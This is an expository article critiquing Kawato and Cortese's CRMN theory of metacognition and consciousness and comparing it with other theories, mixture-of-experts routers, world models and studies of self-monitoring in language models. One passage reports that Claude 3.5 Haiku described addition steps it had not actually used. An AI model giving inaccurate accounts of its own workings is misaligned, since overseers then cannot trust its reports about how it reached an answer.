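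Comparing errors in this way makes sense for choosing a module, because a beginner with no good module for the task still has to act and learn with the best one available. But it is a poor way to judge whether any module matches reality. This looks easy to fix, because the prefrontal network already receives the errors and could check whether the smallest one is small enough.

The entropy measure also conflicts with Kawato and Cortese's statement that consciousness requires high responsibility across the whole hierarchy, with lower and higher levels in agreement. Suppose there are twelve modules, four levels in each of three senses. If all four visual levels have a squared error of 0.1 and the other eight modules have 2, the entropy is 1.59. If only one visual level has the small error, the entropy falls to 0.97. By this measure, a person is more conscious when one visual level is accurate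 than when all four are, which is the opposite of what the explanation of neurofeedback requires. Combining the levels within each sense before calculating the entropy across senses might avoid this.

The prior causes a different problem because the 2021 equations leave out the final division that makes MOSAIC's responsibilities add up to 1. If the three modules in the market example are high-level ones with equal priors of one third, their responsibilities are 0.28, 0.05 and 0.01, which add up to only a third. Entropy is defined for shares that add up to 1, so the formula's result no longer has its usual meaning.

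Learning makes this worse, because the prior is trained to match the responsibilities. A likelihood below 1 makes the responsibility smaller than the prior, so training always lowers the prior. If the prior fully learned its target each time, ten repetitions of the same situation would reduce the colour module's responsibility to 0.06 and the entropy to 0.17, as though the shopper were becoming more clearly conscious of the colour. Restoring MOSAIC's division would remove the problem.

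The result depends heavily on σ. With 10,000 modules, one with a squared error of 0.1 and the rest with 2, the accurate module gets less than half a per cent of the responsibility. Reducing σ² from 0.5 to 0.175 raises its share to about 84 per cent. Haruno and colleagues had already found that σ was critical for learning in the original MOSAIC, where they had to tune it by hand, so they derived a second learning method that adjusted it automatically. Kawato and Cortese do not say how the brain, or an engineer, would set σ or the reward weight *w*.

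## Revision, reception and comparison with current AI, 2022 to 2026

Kawato and Cortese designed the CRMN to explain learning, and their account of consciousness was a by-product. In a 2024 review in *Neuroscience Research*, Cortese and Kawato present this as an advantage, because they think most theories of consciousness describe what happens in the brain during conscious experience without specifying what consciousness is for.

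### Comparison with other theories of consciousness

The vision scientist David Marr held that a full explanation of a brain function covers three levels: the goal of the computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the hardware that runs the algorithm. Cortese and Kawato use these levels to compare the CRMN with four better-known theories.

| Theory | Goal | Algorithm | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
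| CRMN | Maximise reward while learning from few samples | Reinforcement learning with a hierarchy of forward and inverse models | Cortex for the models, basal ganglia for reward, prefrontal cortex for selecting modules |
| Global workspace | Work out which information is relevant | Broadcast selected information across the cortex | Connections between sensory areas and prefrontal cortex |
| Recurrent processing | None given | Form sensory representations through feedback loops | Loops within sensory areas |
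| Higher-order | Separate reliable representations from unreliable ones | Match a representation with a second representation of it | Prefrontal cortex, lower areas and their connections |
| Integrated information | None given | None given | None given |

The last row is empty because integrated information theory doesn't use these levels. It calculates a system's amount of consciousness from its causal structure, meaning how its parts affect one another.

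The table shows that the CRMN covers more than rival theories do, but that does not make it correct. The goal in the table's first row, maximising reward, is also a goal of the brain as a whole. A brain could maximise reward without being conscious, and Cortese and Kawato themselves expect most reinforcement learning to be unconscious. They think consciousness is necessary only for very large problems that involve many senses and levels of the hierarchy.

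They do suggest a more specific function for consciousness, which is to reduce a huge amount of information at each moment to a summary with very few dimensions, perhaps only one. Successive summaries would form an episode. Some brain networks would use the summaries to respond to current events, while others would replay the past or simulate the future to learn from it. The summaries would give both sets of networks a common format. This is a plausible use for compression, but it doesn't explain why the compressed summary should be conscious. An autoencoder also produces compact summaries, and few people think it has experiences.

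The CRMN, like higher-order theory, requires the prefrontal cortex to represent again what a sensory area already represents. It needs only two-way communication between the prefrontal cortex and the selected module, whereas global workspace theory requires a broadcast across the brain.

### Predictions

Cortese and Kawato predict that people can monitor several mental contents at once. Someone who judges both the colour and the motion of a stimulus should rate their confidence in the two judgements as accurately and quickly as they would for one. The prediction loosely fits existing evidence that the brain monitors memory and vision through related but separate mechanisms.

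The 2021 formula makes the prediction less secure, because the modules' responsibilities must add up to a fixed total. If a motion module with the same small error as the colour module were added to the three in the market example, the colour module's share would fall from 0.84 to 0.46, though the shopper would see the colour just as well. If responsibility determines confidence, a second good judgement should make people less confident in the first. Calculating responsibilities separately within each sense could avoid this for sight and hearing, but not for colour and motion, which are both visual.

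Consciousness, by contrast, should have a single content. Cortese and Kawato's example is binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different picture and people usually become aware of the pictures in turn, seldom of a blend. They identify this single content with the entropy of the responsibilities. That can't be quite right, since the entropy is the same whether colour or sound dominates. Elsewhere in the review they give a better description, in which the content is a weighted sum of the few modules with large responsibilities.

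They also predict that metacognition can occur without consciousness, citing their 2020 gambling experiment among others. One measure they rely on compares d′, which measures how well a person tells two stimuli apart, with meta-d′, which measures on the same scale how well the person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the standard theory, confidence uses the same evidence as the decision or a noisier version of it, so meta-d′ should not exceed d′. When it does, the person seems to know more about their accuracy than the decision reveals.

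But Cortese and Kawato acknowledge that meta-d′ could exceed d′ without a separate system for unconscious metacognition. Theoretical work by Miyoshi and Lau shows that this can happen if people base confidence only on the evidence for the option they chose, and the evidence is more variable for some stimuli than for others. Neither score measures awareness, so an experiment would have to assess it separately.

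Surprise is a problem for the model because a large mismatch should keep something out of consciousness, yet people readily notice the unexpected. Cortese and Kawato reply that a large mismatch can make the brain devote more resources to the modules concerned. These then update until the mismatch shrinks, and the person becomes aware of what the modules represent. If so, entropy should start high and fall just before awareness, which an experiment could test.

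The theories' predictions differ most sharply about the prefrontal cortex. The CRMN theory makes it critical for consciousness because the responsibility signals converge there. Global workspace and higher-order theories also give it a central role, while recurrent processing and integrated information theories give it a smaller one. Evidence that people remain fully conscious without this network would count heavily against the CRMN theory, but showing that they need it would not favour that theory over the higher-order theory.

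### How to test the model

Nobody can yet measure a responsibility signal. Cortese and Kawato list three obstacles:

- Researchers cannot observe the pairs of forward and inverse models directly, except perhaps in the visual system.
- They do not know where one module ends and the next begins.
- They have no adequate description of how the brain turns detailed representations into abstract ones.

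Cortese and Kawato propose using a computer model to get around these obstacles. People would perform a task with several dimensions, and a simulated CRMN would perform the same task, calculating a responsibility for each module and an entropy on every trial. Researchers could then look for brain activity that tracks these values. The values would depend on which modules the researchers put into the simulation, so a good match would be weak evidence for the CRMN unless rival models matched less well.

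One proposed experiment uses ambiguous stimuli that combine faint colour, motion and size, or contain only one of these features. Participants would identify the stimulus, rate their confidence and report what they were aware of. Under the model, awareness of a coherent combination requires the brain to compress several features into one low-entropy representation, whereas detecting a single feature does not. Brain scans should therefore show different prefrontal patterns in the two cases.

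Another experiment would use decoded neurofeedback to alter the prefrontal signals. Raising entropy should make people report fewer stimuli that are not there, and lowering it should make them report more. An earlier study trained activity in the prefrontal and visual cortices at the same time, and Cortese and Kawato expect clearer effects from training the prefrontal cortex alone. They would also try to strengthen information transmission between the two areas, which might lower the threshold for detecting a stimulus.

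The neurofeedback experiment is more informative than the 2020 experiment because it manipulates a cause. However, Cortese and Kawato would accept decoded confidence as a substitute for entropy, and many theories link confidence to detection. An experiment would test what is distinctive about the CRMN only if it changed entropy without changing confidence.

### Follow-up and citations

All of this depends on a working simulation. Kawato and Cortese promised a simplified one in 2021, but in 2024 it was still future work, and the suggested starting point was a mixture of experts that learns from reward. It does not seem to have appeared since. ATR's *Publications* (2010), a web page the laboratory updated in March 2026, lists no paper from 2022 to 2025 whose title indicates a simulation of the CRMN, though a paper on another subject could contain one.

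Kawato and Cortese have a grant of 108 million yen for related work from June 2022 to March 2027. KAKEN, Japan's database of public research grants, describes it under the title *Metacognitive control of the neural signals that shape behaviour changes* and lists annual reports for 2022 and 2023. In one line of research, Kawato, Cortese and colleagues study mice that learn to lick in response to one cue and hold back after another. They modelled the cerebellum as a set of modules that receive reward prediction errors. In preliminary results, the model reproduced both the mice's licking and the activity of the nerve fibres that carry error signals into two of the modules. These results support the general idea of modular learning from reward, but the reports describe no prefrontal network or calculation of entropy.

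The other line of research is closer to metacognition. Participants had to adapt when a task's conditions changed without warning, and rated their confidence in both what they had perceived and the rule they were following. According to KAKEN, these ratings helped predict what participants did next. This shows that people can give several kinds of confidence rating in one task, as the CRMN requires. It does not show that they can do so as accurately and quickly as they give a single rating. Cortese's group planned to pilot a neurofeedback experiment next.

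The 2021 paper has had a modest reception outside the laboratory, and some papers that cite it do not discuss its model, the CRMN. For example, Yoshizawa and Mogi's *Metacognitive Closure and Consciousness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites it in a single sentence, as one of two works on metacognition in AI. There is no known independent test or sustained critique of the CRMN.

Some researchers have pursued metacognitive AI without using Kawato and Cortese's cognitive reality monitoring network (CRMN). In *Predictive metacognition*, Luo and Jho (2026) draw on neuroscience to add self-monitoring to language models. They cite an earlier study of pain that Kawato co-authored, but not the CRMN.

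### Selecting experts in current AI

Many current language models are mixtures of experts, and MOSAIC and the CRMN descend from the same type of system. The gating network in these models, called a router, scores the experts in a layer for each token, and only the few with the highest scores run. Training usually includes an adjustment that keeps all the experts in use.

The router corresponds to the CRMN's prior, which Kawato and Cortese liken to the gating network in a mixture of experts. Both use a representation to guess which experts will be useful. The CRMN revises this guess after the modules have produced their estimates and predicted the reward. A standard router does not revise its guess. It does not check the chosen experts' outputs against anything, and a reward can change the router during training but does not help it choose an expert for the current token. A router's scores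 also have an entropy, but low entropy means only that the router has a strong preference, which may be mistaken.

The second step would take a lot of computation. Engineers use mixtures of experts largely because most experts stay idle for any one token, while the CRMN has to run both models in every module to find the mismatches. It could use the prior to shortlist modules, but then it would never compute the small error of a suitable module that the prior had overlooked.

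World models, networks that learn to predict how an agent's surroundings will change, offer a closer parallel to the mismatch. Taniguchi, Murata and colleagues (2023) describe the usual training objective in *World models and predictive coding for cognitive and developmental robotics*. It penalises the network for failing to reconstruct what the robot's sensors observed, and for disagreement between two estimates of the present state, one inferred from the observations and the other predicted from the previous state and action.

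The second penalty is similar to the CRMN's mismatch, but it trains a single model rather than choosing among many. The first penalty is just as important, because without it both estimates could agree perfectly by settling on the same constant value, which would contain no information about the world. The CRMN has a similar risk when it selects modules by agreement, and it relies on reward to prevent this. Taniguchi and colleagues listed the coordination of specialised modules as an open problem for robotics, so the CRMN's selection rule could be useful to engineers if a simulation showed that it worked.

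### Self-monitoring in language models

Kawato and Cortese wanted engineers to build metacognition into AI. Researchers have since found some self-monitoring in language models that were not designed for it. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether models have access to their own internal states. They paired questions with a false claim, such as that the capital of France is New York, and let the model reason before answering.

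To measure how strongly the model represented each answer, the researchers copied its internal activity into a neutral prompt and checked whether the resulting text mentioned Paris or New York. They repeated this across many layers and points in the reasoning, and sorted the scores into low, middle and high. They then showed the model 30 questions labelled with its own scores and asked it to label the other 810. They did not explain what the labels meant or show the model its internal activity.

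| Model | Score for the true answer | Score for the false answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | 48% correct | 42% correct | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 46% correct | 54% correct | 33% |

Two further results make it unlikely that the models did this well only by using which kinds of question tend to get which label. Where the two models' scores differed, each model predicted its own scores better than the other's. The researchers also inserted a representation of the false answer into Gemma's internal activity without changing the text. The share of questions for which Gemma rated the false answer "high" rose from 17 to 47 per cent, whereas inserting an unrelated representation had little effect.

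Llama also seemed to act on conflict between its representations. When instructed to trust the user, it accepted the false claim in 39 per cent of low-conflict cases and 53 per cent of high-conflict cases. When instructed to trust its own knowledge, the rate fell from 11 to 7 per cent as conflict increased. The model followed both instructions more closely when the conflict was stronger. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call this supportive evidence of monitoring, but add that only a study of the underlying mechanism could confirm it.

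This ability is limited, and both models are well behind the best systems of late 2026. Language models can also give false accounts of how they work. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), an earlier study using the same kind of test, gives the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. The model combined several internal processes, one of which estimated the sum as near 92, but when asked for its method, it described steps it had not used.

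Still, the ability arose without the architecture that Kawato and Cortese proposed. Gemma and Llama are standard networks with no experts to choose among, no paired forward and inverse models and no separate network for monitoring. The CRMN is therefore not necessary for this basic kind of self-monitoring, though it might produce a better kind. The experiment could not test whether the CRMN makes learning faster, which is its main purpose, because the models' parameters did not change.

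Engineers can also train self-monitoring directly. Luo and Jho fine-tuned two small language models on 4,000 examples so that they would answer a question and estimate the probability that the answer was correct. They added a second penalty to the usual one for predicting text:

penalty = −[y ln c + (1 − y) ln(1 − c)]

Here *c* is the model's confidence and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is 90 per cent confident incurs a penalty of 0.11 if right and 2.30 if wrong, so it learns not to be confident without good reason. The training reduced the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, by 11.6 per cent in one model and 17.2 per cent in the other. The improvement carried over to unfamiliar types of task.

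This method needs a label for every training answer, a requirement Kawato and Cortese objected to in Gershman's discriminator. The objection matters little for language models, because engineers have plenty of questions with known answers. An animal has no such labels, but the rewards it receives could train its confidence in much the same way. Luo and Jho note that the weights their models use for monitoring are spread throughout the network, not confined to a distinct module. Like the previous result, theirs gives engineers no particular reason to build a prefrontal network into an AI system.

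### Could the right computation make a machine conscious?

Because the CRMN defines consciousness by a computation, it implies that a machine carrying out that computation would be conscious. The neuroscientists Anil Seth and Giulio Tononi and the philosopher Ned Block doubt that computation is enough for consciousness.

Someone who accepts Tononi's integrated information theory could reject the premise. As Cortese and Kawato describe it, the theory implies that systems with feedback loops are always conscious and systems without them never are. Engineers can often replace a network that has loops with a longer, loop-free network that produces the same outputs. Under the theory, only the first would be conscious, so producing the right outputs cannot be enough for consciousness. Cortese and Kawato mention severe doubts about the theory, including objections to its axioms.

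A defender of the premise can reply that the two networks produce the same outputs by different computations, and that the difference matters. This reply is consistent with the CRMN, in which Kawato and Cortese define consciousness by internal quantities rather than behaviour. But the defender would still have to show that low entropy is the right internal quantity. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took their test from a list of possible indicators of consciousness that Patrick Butlin and colleagues drew up in 2023, and they state that passing it does not prove a model conscious.

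The CRMN's account of learning does not depend on whether computation is enough for consciousness. If it is not, a machine built on the model could still monitor its own representations and learn from few examples, without any experience of doing so.
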